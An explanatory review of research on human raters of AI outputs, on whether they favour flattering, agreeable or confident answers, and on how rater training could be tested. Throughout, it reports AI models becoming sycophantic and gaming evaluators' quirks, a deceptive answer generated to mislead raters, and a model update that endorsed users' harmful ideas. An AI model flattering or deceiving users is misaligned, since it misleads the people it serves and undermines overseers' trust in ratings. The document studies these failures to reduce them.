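# Training human raters of AI systems to resist agreeable and fluent answers

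## Who judges AI outputs, and how are they prepared for it?

Rater training prepares people to judge the outputs of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It can include instruction, worked examples, practice with feedback and simple warnings. A rater reads text from a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, and scores it or compares it with another text. Developers use these judgements to train models and to decide which model is best. Flattery, agreement, a confident tone and good prose can sway raters, as they sway other readers, and training on swayed judgements may produce a model that pleases people instead of informing them. One response is to teach raters to look past these qualities. "Integrity training" is a loose label for such programmes, not an established term.

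### The rater's task

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that lightning never strikes the same place twice, and asks whether it would be safe to sit out a storm under an oak that lightning hit last week. One answer praises the user's reasoning and says the oak is a good choice. The other explains that lightning can strike the same spot again, that tall trees are dangerous in a storm, and that the user should go indoors or sit in a car. A rater reads the question and both answers and records which answer is better, and this record is called a preference label.

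Most people would probably get this one right because they already know, or half know, the fact about lightning. If the mistaken belief were about depreciation rules or the side effects of a heart drug, a rater with no expertise and a couple of minutes would have to look it up or judge by how the two answers read.

Developers collect labels in bulk because a single one has little effect. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes how a team at OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, used them. Raters compared nearly 65,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. The team used these labels to train a reward model, a second model that gives each text a numerical score, until it tended to give higher scores to the summaries raters had chosen. The team then tuned the summarising model to produce text with high scores, while penalising it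 for drifting too far from its starting point. This last step is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries outputs and shifts toward those that earn more reward. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it from summaries to a wide range of requests, producing InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

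A reward model can score answers that no rater has read, on subjects that no rater has considered, so a bias in the raters' labels can affect far more than the pairs they compared. If raters picked the flattering answer a little too often across thousands of pairs, the reward model could start to reward praise itself. A model trained that way may become sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with users, flatters them or validates what they say without good reason. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy says that such a model shapes its responses to "exploit quirks in the human evaluators" without improving the responses.

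Developers also use raters' preferences to test the finished model. Ouyang and colleagues made these preferences their main measure of success. An error that most raters share would therefore raise a model's reward during training and then its test score, so the test would not reveal the error.

### Kinds of rater

Contract raters stay with a project for weeks or months, usually through a freelance platform or a labelling company, so a developer can instruct them, track their work and dismiss them. Ouyang and colleagues used about 40. They acknowledged that their method fits a model to the stated preferences of those raters and of the researchers, not to human values at large. Projects have since grown, and some at OpenAI have more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document that Cox obtained for the news site 404 Media (*People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI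 to Train the AI*, 2026).

Crowdworkers take small tasks from an online marketplace such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, often with little contact with whoever posted them. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built its early training data this way. When Anthropic began selecting which workers to keep, only roughly twenty of them accounted for about 80% of the data.

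Subject experts bring knowledge that ordinary raters lack. For one of the tasks in *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), professional translators had marked the errors in machine translations. "Expert" is also a job title. Mercor, which supplies contractors for work on OpenAI's models, calls them experts and told Cox that it hires them for their expertise and judgement, but someone hired this way may not know the subject of a given prompt.

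Users also judge AI outputs when they click thumbs up or thumbs down under an answer. They are judging replies to their own questions, nobody has instructed them, and training raters does not affect their feedback.

In most contract work, the rater does not know the person who wrote the prompt, and Ouyang and colleagues warned that the rater may therefore misread what the user wanted. Anthropic's crowdworkers were both users and raters. They wrote their own messages to the model, saw two replies, and chose the one to continue with. This arrangement prevents that misreading, but it also exposes raters to any flattery aimed at the user.

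### Three senses of "agreeable"

An answer can agree with the user, as the first answer about the oak does. It can also agree with the rater, who may hold the same belief about lightning or share a political opinion the answer expresses. And it can sound agreeable whatever position it takes, because it is warm, assured, long or well laid out. The correction about lightning could be as friendly and fluent as the answer that agrees with the user.

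If a user believes that lightning never strikes the same place twice, a rater who knows better will lean toward the answer that corrects the user, but a rater who shares the mistake has no contrary belief to steer them away from the flattering answer. Anthropic's 2022 set-up could not separate these two cases because the user and the rater were the same person. A contract rater who reads a stranger's prompt can at least notice that the answer is pandering to someone else.

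Agreeableness bias is a rater's tendency to judge an answer better because it agrees, flatters or validates, when the substance is equal. Fluency bias is the same tendency toward polish, confidence, length or layout. Bai and colleagues published an example of fluency bias alone, in which a user asks how American presidential elections work. In one answer, the assistant apologises, says it doesn't know and suggests Google. In the other, it gives a tidy account of the Electoral College and attributes it to a government website, but wrongly says that a candidate needs 250 electors to win and that this is nearly all of them. Anthropic's reward model scored the wrong answer far above the honest one. The researchers had written both answers, and they suggested that the model failed partly because it had trained only on machine-written ones. The honest answer was also useless, so even a careful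 rater might hesitate over this pair.

Raters may favour answers that agree with the user or with their own opinions, and training has to treat these two tendencies differently. Raters can learn to check whether the user's message contains a false or doubtful claim and whether an answer merely goes along with it. It is much harder for them to notice that an answer agrees with their own opinion, because the answer just seems right. A fact-check or a second rater is likely to help more with this second tendency than the rater's own effort to be impartial.

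### The parts of a training programme

Most programmes prepare raters with a similar set of methods. Written guidelines define a good answer and rank accuracy, helpfulness and tone by importance. Worked examples apply the guidelines to real cases and explain each verdict. A qualifying test screens out people whose judgements differ too much from a reference. In calibration sessions, raters score the same items, compare their results with each other or with a reference score, and discuss the differences. After that, the developer can mix unannounced items with known answers into the ordinary work and tell raters which ones they missed. When raters disagree, someone reviews the case and may find a rater's mistake or a gap in the guidelines.

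Kasner and colleagues recruited people through the Prolific marketplace to mark errors in machine-written weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports. Candidates completed a detailed tutorial, with guidelines and an example of each type of error, and then marked five texts that the researchers had already annotated. To pass, they needed an overlap score above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 230 candidates, 50 passed and 45 took the job. Each then received 32 texts, seven of which the researchers had also annotated to check the quality of the work. The pass mark was higher than the average score of 0.444 with which the seven in-house annotators had matched each other on the full set of twelve reference texts. A qualifying test of this kind measures how closely candidates match a reference made by people who disagree among themselves.

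In *Help Me Write a Story*, Rashkin, Clark and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) asked 64 annotators to judge language models' feedback on short stories, many of which the researchers had deliberately damaged. The annotators first completed a tutorial, had instructions with examples available throughout, and wrote their own feedback on each story before seeing the model's. The median item took them 82 seconds. They almost always agreed on whether a model had praised the story or suggested changes, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. When a model had called a story perfect, their agreement on whether it deserved that praise was only 0.15. The researchers reasonably attributed this to the subjectivity of the question, and the instructions had told annotators to use their best judgement. But raters must decide whether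 praise is deserved to recognise flattery, and these annotators still disagreed widely about that after a tutorial of the usual kind.

Training raters to resist agreeable answers would require material that ordinary programmes can do without. Its guidelines would warn against favouring an answer because it goes along with the user, echoes the rater's own opinion or sounds sure. Practice pairs would isolate these temptations. Some would match two answers in substance but make one warmer or longer, some would set a polished answer containing an error beside a plain correct one, and others would follow the oak example. The set would also need pairs in which the user is right and the agreeing answer is better, because otherwise a trainee could get full marks by rejecting everything friendly. The reference answers would have to rest on facts that someone can check, or the trainee would only be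 learning the trainer's taste.

### What developers have documented

In earlier summarisation work by Ziegler and colleagues, raters liked the model's summaries but researchers found them fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore prepared raters much more closely for their 2020 project. The researchers made many comparisons themselves and discussed their disagreements with a few hired raters before drafting instructions for everyone else. New raters were paid to work through a shared set of examples, and on some of them they learned at once which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. During the main work, 10 to 20% of each rater's questions came from a common pool, so that the team could compare raters and show them where they differed. The team also provided a chat room, office hours and occasional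 video calls. Before comparing two summaries, raters wrote down what they took each one to mean without having seen the original post. This precaution against smooth but ambiguous wording resembles the DeepMind annotators' practice of writing their own feedback first.

On one subset of the comparisons, these raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, and about 95% of the time in cases they had discussed. Discussion can evidently bring people to a common answer, but agreement rates cannot show whether that answer is right. OpenAI changed how it collected data at the same time as it increased the preparation, and it had no comparison group of unprepared raters, so the project gives no estimate of the preparation's effect.

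OpenAI relied more on selection for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues tested how often applicants agreed with researchers when flagging sensitive text and ranking answers, with a soft cut-off of 75% for both, and scored the replies applicants wrote to sensitive prompts. Those hired went through onboarding and received detailed instructions and a chat room for questions. The team later hired a second group from the same suppliers without the screening test, to find out whether other people shared the raters' preferences. This second group agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, against 72.6% for the screened raters. Screening had not made the raters more uniform, though the figures don't show which group judged better.

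Anthropic deliberately did much less to prepare its raters. Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers apply their own ideas of helpfulness and harmlessness, hoping that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would work as well as a smaller set of carefully checked labels. They chose workers by spot-checking their writing, guessing that people who write well and hold interesting conversations also judge well. In a later comparison, the crowdworkers' labels agreed with those of Anthropic's researchers about 63% of the time, which the researchers called poor compared with OpenAI's figure. Preparation may account for only part of the gap, because open-ended conversation is harder to judge than a short summary.

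All three projects gave raters some guidance about honesty or style. OpenAI's published instructions for InstructGPT count long, rambling answers as a fault, and they cover the case of the oak almost exactly. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a good answer refutes the premise, and one that calls the matter unclear falls short. But those instructions come from the final evaluation, in which raters put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness for most tasks. When the same raters were producing the training labels, OpenAI had them put helpfulness to the user first. For borderline cases in the evaluation, they were to ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant, which allows their own liking for warmth or polish to affect the rating.

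The guidance for summaries was more mixed. OpenAI listed six qualities in rough order of weight, with clarity above accuracy. For news articles, the company asked raters to care less about fluid sentences because the human-written reference summaries had begun as bullet points, and the researchers did not want raters to mark them down for choppiness. The instruction was not meant as a general safeguard against fluency bias. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward only answers that were both helpful and honest, but it did not expect them to check many facts. The crowdworkers often preferred answers with web links that did not work, which they could have discovered by clicking the links.

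Developers have published little about how they instruct raters for current systems, and some of what is known comes from leaks. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, described instruction guides for a project in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations. The contractors read the user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique a set of replies. Internal documents show them working to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and less inclined to present itself as a person. OpenAI had a recent reason to want this, because an update it released to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 had endorsed users' harmful ideas, as Georgetown Law recounts. One of the leaked guides also requires an excellent response to be helpful, accurate and written in a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Contractors must therefore reward warmth and penalise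 flattery in the same reply, and how they distinguish the two depends on how the guides explain "appropriately". The published extracts include no worked examples of the difference and no rule on length or confidence. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review, but the article gives no details of its instructions.

Developers have been more open about the standards they set for machines. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, consists mainly of instructions to the model. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog in May 2026, Anthropic described an automatic classifier it had used to detect sycophancy in conversations with Claude. The criteria were willingness to push back, to hold a position when challenged, to speak frankly and to give praise in proportion to merit. The classifier found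 sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, and in 38% of those about spirituality. A human rater could use the same criteria, though the DeepMind annotators could not agree on proportionate praise.

Recent reporting describes contractors who check other contractors' work, but mainly to catch cheating. OpenAI bars its contractors from using AI to rate answers, and reviewers look for repetitive wording, telltale punctuation and suspicious speed. An internal document instructs reviewers, "Do not tell evaluators why you suspect AI." This secrecy makes sense for catching cheaters, but teaching raters to judge better requires giving them reasons. Motivation is another obstacle. One contractor, who has worked on models for several companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. Better guidelines would not improve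 that person's ratings, but unannounced items with known answers might reveal the bad ones.

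## Do raters favour agreeable and fluent answers?

Raters favour some agreeable and fluent answers, but the bias is smaller and less consistent than warnings about flattery tend to imply. They overlook far more errors when an answer sounds confident, and they like lists. But when researchers pad an answer with extra words or jargon, most raters pick the plainer version, and flattery aimed at a stranger barely sways them on average. Users who judge replies about their own lives are easier to sway, or at least more likely to mark down a reply that contradicts them.

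Testing for either bias requires two answers of equal substance, and ordinary preference labels rarely come from such pairs. An answer that agrees with the user may win because it flatters or because the user was right, and a long answer may win because it contains more information. Studies of existing labels therefore measure the bias only roughly. Experiments that change one quality at a time isolate its effect better, but they use more artificial answers.

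### Agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, showed that five AI assistants were all sycophantic and then asked whether raters had encouraged it. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data, in which crowdworkers had chosen the better answer. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive, friendlier or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to predict the crowdworkers' choices from these features. The regression adds the weights of the features on which the first answer came out ahead, subtracts the weights of those on which it fell behind, and converts the total into a probability that the crowdworker preferred the first answer. It predicted 71.3% of the choices in data it had not been fitted to, about as many as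 a large reward model trained on the same labels.

The crowdworkers were also the users, so an answer that matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences matched their own. This match was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer they chose, though assertiveness was sometimes a stronger one. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, so an answer with an advantage on one feature would be chosen at most about 56 times in 100 instead of 50.

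Agreeing with a user is often right, which complicates any finding that raters favour agreeable answers. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) sorted the comparisons in the Anthropic data by whether the user's claim deserved agreement. An automated grader placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Crowdworkers had preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points, and the two answers tied in the rest. In Community Alignment, a collection of comparisons by annotators in five countries, the gap was only 1.5 points.

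Much of the crowdworkers' preference for agreement was in cases where the user's claim was valid. The gap was 14.5 points when the user had made a valid factual claim, and 3.4 points when the user had made an invalid claim about morals or relationships. On those invalid claims, the Community Alignment annotators leaned the other way by 2.3 points. The gap for Anthropic's crowdworkers also fell from 12.5 points on low-stakes claims to 2.9 on high-stakes ones. It was 14.7 points on contested moral questions, where it is hard to say whether the agreeing answer was at fault. Real pairs of answers differ in much besides agreement, so even the gap on invalid claims may not be entirely due to bias.

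Sharma and colleagues also ran a test in which the agreeing answer was always meant to be wrong. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. One answer explained why the user was mistaken, and the other argued that the user was right. The second answer went well beyond ordinary flattery, because the researchers had told a language model to deceive the reader subtly and had used a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts. Five crowdworkers compared each pair, giving 1,330 judgements. The researchers asked them only which answer was better and told them not to look anything up.

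The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The researchers graded difficulty by the probability that Claude 2 assigned to each claim. One easy misconception was that an object at rest has no energy, and one hard misconception was that Georgia grows more peaches than any other US state. The paper's most alarming percentages describe the reward model used for Claude 2, not people. That model scored the deceptive answer above a bare denial, such as "I don't think that's right", 95% of the time. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the deceptive answer above a full explanation 45% of the time.

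This test measures how well people spot a well-argued falsehood more than how much they enjoy agreement. The crowdworkers were judging a stranger's claim and had no stake in it. If they did not know where peaches grow, being warier of flattery would not have helped them.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, came closer to isolating flattery. They had a language model rewrite an answer to add one quality, then rewrite the result to remove it. Because both answers in each comparison were machine rewrites, raters were less likely to be reacting to side effects of the rewriting. For sycophancy, the researchers used 100 questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" One answer validated the user's perspective and mirrored their language, and the other did not. Three raters from the Prolific marketplace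 judged each pair. They could call a tie and had to explain their choice.

The majority chose the sycophantic answer about half the time. After the researchers removed ties and three-way splits, 85 pairs remained, so a true rate of roughly 40 to 60% would fit the result. The raters also agreed poorly with each other. They scored 74.1% on a measure that counts a unanimous vote as full agreement and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds, while three people choosing at random between the two answers would average 75%. The raters may have been indifferent to the flattery, or some may have liked it while others disliked it.

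This experiment gives little reason to think that contract raters reward a pleasant, validating tone for its own sake, but they might respond differently to heavier praise or a long conversation. The flattery was mild, because the model was instructed not to overdo it when rewriting, and it came in a single reply to someone other than the rater. The answer also didn't have to endorse a factual error.

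### Confidence

The evidence that a confident tone hides errors is stronger. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. They varied the tone with an instruction that raters never saw. In one version, they told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if it knew the topic very well. In another, they asked for caution and uncertainty, as if the topic were unfamiliar. They also asked for simple or complex language in other versions.

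Separate groups of crowdworkers marked errors, scored overall quality, and rated how assertive and complex each answer was. Since the instruction might change how many errors an answer actually contained, the researchers themselves annotated 300 examples for each type of error to estimate the true error rate.

Crowdworkers marked factual errors in 4.3% of answers written with no instruction about tone, while the researchers found them in 20.3%. In assertive answers, the researchers found more errors (24.6%) but the crowdworkers marked fewer (2.2%). The figures were much closer for cautious answers, at 12.5% for the researchers and 7.1% for the crowdworkers. If the errors the crowdworkers marked were real, they caught about a fifth of those in ordinary answers, fewer than a tenth in assertive answers and more than half in cautious ones. Their instructions asked them to check facts on Wikipedia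 or Google.

The cautious answers are an imperfect comparison. They tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. Models instructed to be cautious also refused to answer 24% of the time, compared with 3.5% normally, and the researchers left these refusals out of the figures. The researchers knew what they were testing when they annotated their own sample, which may have affected their counts. Still, shorter answers cannot explain why the crowdworkers marked half as many errors in assertive answers as in ordinary ones, when the researchers found more errors in the assertive answers.

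In a study by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers' judgements were more closely related to how assertive an answer was than to how complex its language was. They marked factual errors in 5.1% of answers written in simple language and 4.4% of those in complex language, a difference that was not significant. Answers that one group rated as more assertive tended to get higher quality scores from another group, with a correlation of 0.68. The researchers could not say whether confidence made answers seem better or good answers came across as confident.

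A general impression of an answer can also affect how raters judge its accuracy. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that belonged to a different prompt. The crowdworkers correctly marked it as irrelevant but also marked it as factually wrong more often, although the researchers had told them to judge facts regardless of the request. When a different group scored overall quality, refusing to answer lowered a model's score much more than a factual error did.

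Hosking and colleagues suggested that a curated pool of trained and motivated raters might reduce these problems, but they did not test one.

### Length, lists, jargon and vagueness

Bharadwaj and colleagues applied their rewriting method to four qualities besides sycophancy. They compared the raters' choices with those of four reward models, all trained on the same preference dataset. The table shows how often each group chose the answer with the added quality.

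| Added quality | Human judges | Reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| List structure | About as often as the reward models | 89.5% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Sycophancy | About 50% | Slightly less often than the human judges |
| Vagueness | Much less often than the reward models | About 61% |

Three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves, because the pairs concerned research on language processing, which few crowdworkers know well. The vagueness result is therefore not evidence about ordinary raters. On the other qualities, the raters resisted padding and needless technical terms, were split on flattery, and strongly preferred lists.

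The result for length seems to conflict with the common belief that raters like long answers. Hosking and colleagues did find that quality scores rose with length until answers became repetitive. But their longer answers could contain more information, whereas Bharadwaj and colleagues had told the model to lengthen an answer and change nothing else. Raters may well prefer longer answers because they usually learn more from them, and still dislike padding when they see it beside the shorter version.

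The experiment may also have made raters unusually careful. Each could judge at most three pairs per study and had to justify every choice in writing, while a production rater may work through many pairs in a day. Isolating one quality also makes it easier to notice. In 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data, where answers differed in many ways, people chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer had it, and the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one had a list. Some of the raters' resistance to jargon in the experiment may therefore disappear in ordinary work.

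Reward models can exaggerate a slight tendency in their training data, and automated judges can be more biased than people. Bharadwaj and colleagues also asked three commercial language models to compare the answers, and the models chose the sycophantic one about 75 to 85% of the time. Human raters would not necessarily prefer a flattering answer just because an automated judge does.

The researchers also tried to correct the reward models without changing the raters, using a technique called counterfactual data augmentation. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given fault and had GPT-4o rewrite the losing answer to add it. They then trained the reward models on the new pairs, with the original winner still marked as better. For jargon, this gave the models examples in which the answer full of technical terms loses.

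The intervention brought the models closer to people overall. The average difference between how often models and people chose the altered answer fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Disagreement on individual pairs fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly because the models favoured jargon and vagueness less. Scores on a general test of reward models barely changed. However, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy and from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists. Both increases are small enough to be due to chance. The researchers attribute them to overcorrection, since the models had not favoured either quality more than people did. A developer might want a reward model that penalises flattery more than raters do, in which case agreement with raters is the wrong measure of success.

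### Users judging their own conversations

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on personal conflicts, involving 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute adapted from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either endorsed the poster's behaviour or sided with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not.

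People rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. In the preprint, which covered one of the imagined-dispute experiments and the live chat, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported quality ratings about 9% higher in both (0.64 and 0.46 points on a seven-point scale). The sycophantic replies also left people more convinced that they were in the right. It made no significant difference to that conviction whether the reply's style was warm and human or neutral and machine-like, so the endorsement itself seems to have persuaded them.

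Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a similar preference for agreeable answers in votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users put questions to two models and choose the better answer. The gap in favour of the more agreeable answer was 8.6 points overall, slightly smaller than among Anthropic's crowdworkers. When the user had made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the gap rose to 23.4 points, compared with 3.4 among the crowdworkers. It was also larger for high-stakes claims (16.3 points) than for low-stakes ones (7.8 points), while the crowdworkers showed the reverse pattern. The two groups saw different conversations and models, so their roles may not explain the whole contrast.

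Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering reply with a critical one, so we cannot tell from the ratings whether people rewarded the flattery or punished the criticism. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) added a baseline, an ordinary assistant with no special instructions. The study used hidden instructions to give the same OpenAI model three other personas. The "objective" one judged claims on their merits and was told to stay respectful, while the other two were mildly or strongly sycophantic. Two hundred people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, with one of the four versions.

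The objective persona was the most accurate when a user kept pushing a wrong or alternative answer. In a separate automated test of this, it ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the baseline and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic persona. But the people in the discussions rated it lower for respect than the strongly sycophantic persona (3.66 vs. 4.47 out of 5). They were also less satisfied with it than with the baseline (3.76 vs. 4.41) and trusted it less (3.73 vs. 4.26).

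Neither sycophantic persona scored significantly higher than the baseline, which suggests that users were marking down disagreement more than rewarding extra flattery. But the baseline already took the user's side 72 to 80% of the time on three sets of opinion questions, where 50% would be neutral. Naveed and Fain changed tone and agreement together, so users may have disliked the way the objective persona disagreed rather than the disagreement itself. Because the accuracy test was separate from the policy discussions, the low ratings do not mean that anyone knowingly preferred a wrong answer.

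*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found little sign that users will seek out ever more flattering models. Each of the 1,510 participants made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning and then, for about two-thirds of the decisions, talked to a chatbot before making a final choice. The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning. For a more sycophantic version, the figure was 77%.

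After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they wanted the same one again. They did not know which version they had used, and for a random 1% of them one of these choices took effect. Participants rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They also asked for it again 1.5 percentage points less often, though this difference was only marginally significant. These effects are tiny, but they are in the opposite direction from the prediction that more flattery will attract more users.

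Compared with having no chat, the ordinary chatbot brought the final choices of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by about 0.22 standard deviations. The more sycophantic version removed most of this effect, but it did not leave people significantly further apart than having no chat. Participants did not ask for AI help more often on the tasks where it did less to bring choices together.

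Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already offer about as much validation as users want. That would fit Naveed and Fain's results, in which users disliked the objective persona but gained nothing from extra sycophancy. It is also compatible with the results of Cheng and colleagues, because their comparison reply told people they were in the wrong. The subject probably matters too, since advice to invest less in shares is easier to accept than advice to apologise to a friend.

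### What training would have to correct

Training for contract raters should first address the errors they miss in confident answers. Hosking and colleagues had already asked their crowdworkers to check facts, so adding another instruction to the guidelines is unlikely to be enough. Training would need to get raters to pick out the claims in an answer and check them before judging the whole answer. When raters cannot check a claim and do not know the subject, as in the misconception test, they need sources or an expert. Practice in resisting persuasion might only make them distrust true answers as well as false ones.

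Training raters against length or jargon could do harm if it taught them to distrust every detailed or technical answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters already disliked padding when they could see it clearly, but they may need practice in noticing it when answers also differ in other ways. Before training raters against lists, the developer needs to decide when a preference for them is a fault, because a list can make instructions easier to follow.

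Agreeableness bias matters more for raters who judge replies to their own messages, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did. Practising on strangers' prompts, like the one about the oak, would only partly prepare such raters. They would also need practice with replies that contradict their own beliefs.

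## How would one tell that training had improved a rater's judgement?

Training raters to resist agreeable answers could make them choose such answers less often and still worsen their judgement, because some of the answers they now reject are the better ones. A test of the training therefore has to include pairs in which the agreeable answer is better. Let H be the rate at which a rater chooses the agreeable answer when it is better, and F the rate when it is worse. A perfect rater would have an H of 1 and an F of 0.

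### Better judgement or more suspicion

Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology for studying uncertain decisions, converts H and F into two other numbers. It assumes that each pair gives the rater a noisy impression of how much better the agreeable answer is. These impressions form a bell curve across pairs in which the agreeable answer is better, and a second bell curve, equally wide but centred lower, across pairs in which it is worse. The rater chooses the agreeable answer whenever the impression exceeds a threshold.

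Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The response criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on the standard bell curve below which that proportion of the curve lies, measured in standard deviations from the average. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.4) is −0.25. A rater with a negative c chooses the agreeable answer readily, and a rise in c means the rater has become more reluctant to choose it.

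Suppose a rater starts with an H of 0.90 and an F of 0.60, and could take either of two invented training programmes. The last two rows of the table assume that the agreeable answer is better in 80% of pairs.

| | Before training | After Programme A | After Programme B |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| F | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Sensitivity (d') | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.53 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.77 | −0.26 | −0.51 |
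| Agreeable answer chosen | 84% | 70.4% | 80% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 74.4% | 84% |

Programme A makes the rater more suspicious but no better at telling good answers from bad. The rate at which the rater accepts bad answers (F) falls by 20 percentage points and the rate for good answers (H) by only 12, but z(H) and z(F) both fall by 0.51. Accuracy drops from 80% (0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.40) to 74.4% (0.8 × 0.78 + 0.2 × 0.60). Under Programme B, the rater rejects more of the bad agreeable answers and accepts as many good ones as before, so accuracy rises to 84%.

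A developer who counted only agreeable choices would prefer Programme A, because it reduces them more. A test containing only flattering errors would not distinguish between the programmes, since F falls to 0.40 under both.

Whether extra suspicion does harm depends on how often the agreeable answer is better. If it is better in half of pairs, Programme A raises accuracy from 65% to 69%, but if it is better in more than 62.5%, the programme lowers accuracy. The harm done by each kind of error also matters, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for the best criterion that takes into account both this harm and the mix of cases. In 1,000 pairs where the agreeable answer is better 80% of the time, Programme A makes the rater reject 96 more good agreeable answers and 40 more bad ones. This is worthwhile only if accepting a bad agreeable answer does at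 least 2.4 times as much damage as rejecting a good one, which might be true of medical advice but probably not of recipes.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, produced a shift of this kind in language models that had to decide whether an action was warranted. They altered copies of the models to act more readily, then trained the original models to imitate those copies. The criterion moved with no significant change in sensitivity. Accuracy rose in models that had been too cautious and fell in those that had been too ready to act.

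People can change in the same way. The online game Bad News teaches players to recognise misinformation by having them spread it. A randomised trial, *Good News about Bad News*, reported a substantial effect (0.60 standard deviations) on how reliable players thought headlines were. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) summarises a reanalysis of that trial and others. The reanalysis used ratings of true and false headlines to measure discrimination at every cut-off on the rating scale, which avoids assuming two equally wide bell curves. Players in the trial had become more suspicious of headlines in general, but not significantly better at telling true from false. Most of the other experiments showed the same pattern, though a few later ones found small gains in discrimination.

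An example closer to Programme B is *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026), which tested 32 US government analysts on sorting real photographs from AI-generated images, before and after a 30-minute lesson on telltale faults. Sensitivity rose by 0.36, and the criterion moved slightly, but not significantly, toward calling images fake. The headline nine-point rise in accuracy is too high because it comes from a regression term that, in this design, reflects the difference in difficulty between the two sets of images. Averaging the two groups' scores before and after the lesson gives a gain of between five and six points.

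### Agreement and severity

Developers often judge raters by how often they agree with each other, but agreement can stay the same while accuracy improves. If two raters like the one in the example make their errors independently, they agree on 76% of pairs both before training and after Programme B, although each is more accurate afterwards. Raters who always chose the agreeable answer would agree with each other on every pair, including those where that answer is worse.

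The same problem affects any test that uses human labels as the reference. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a way to decide whether an AI judge can replace human annotators, acknowledges that a judge that repeats the annotators' errors will agree with them. A majority vote does not remove errors that annotators share. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) examined 91 conversations in which the majority of human annotators disagreed with the majority of AI models about the user's intent, and found two kinds of systematic human error.

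Some projects measure agreement and accuracy separately. In *Play Favorites* (2025), the three raters of each answer all gave the same score 81% of the time, and their average accuracy was 91% on a sample that a more experienced team had also scored. The accuracy figure is more informative, but it still measures agreement with other people.

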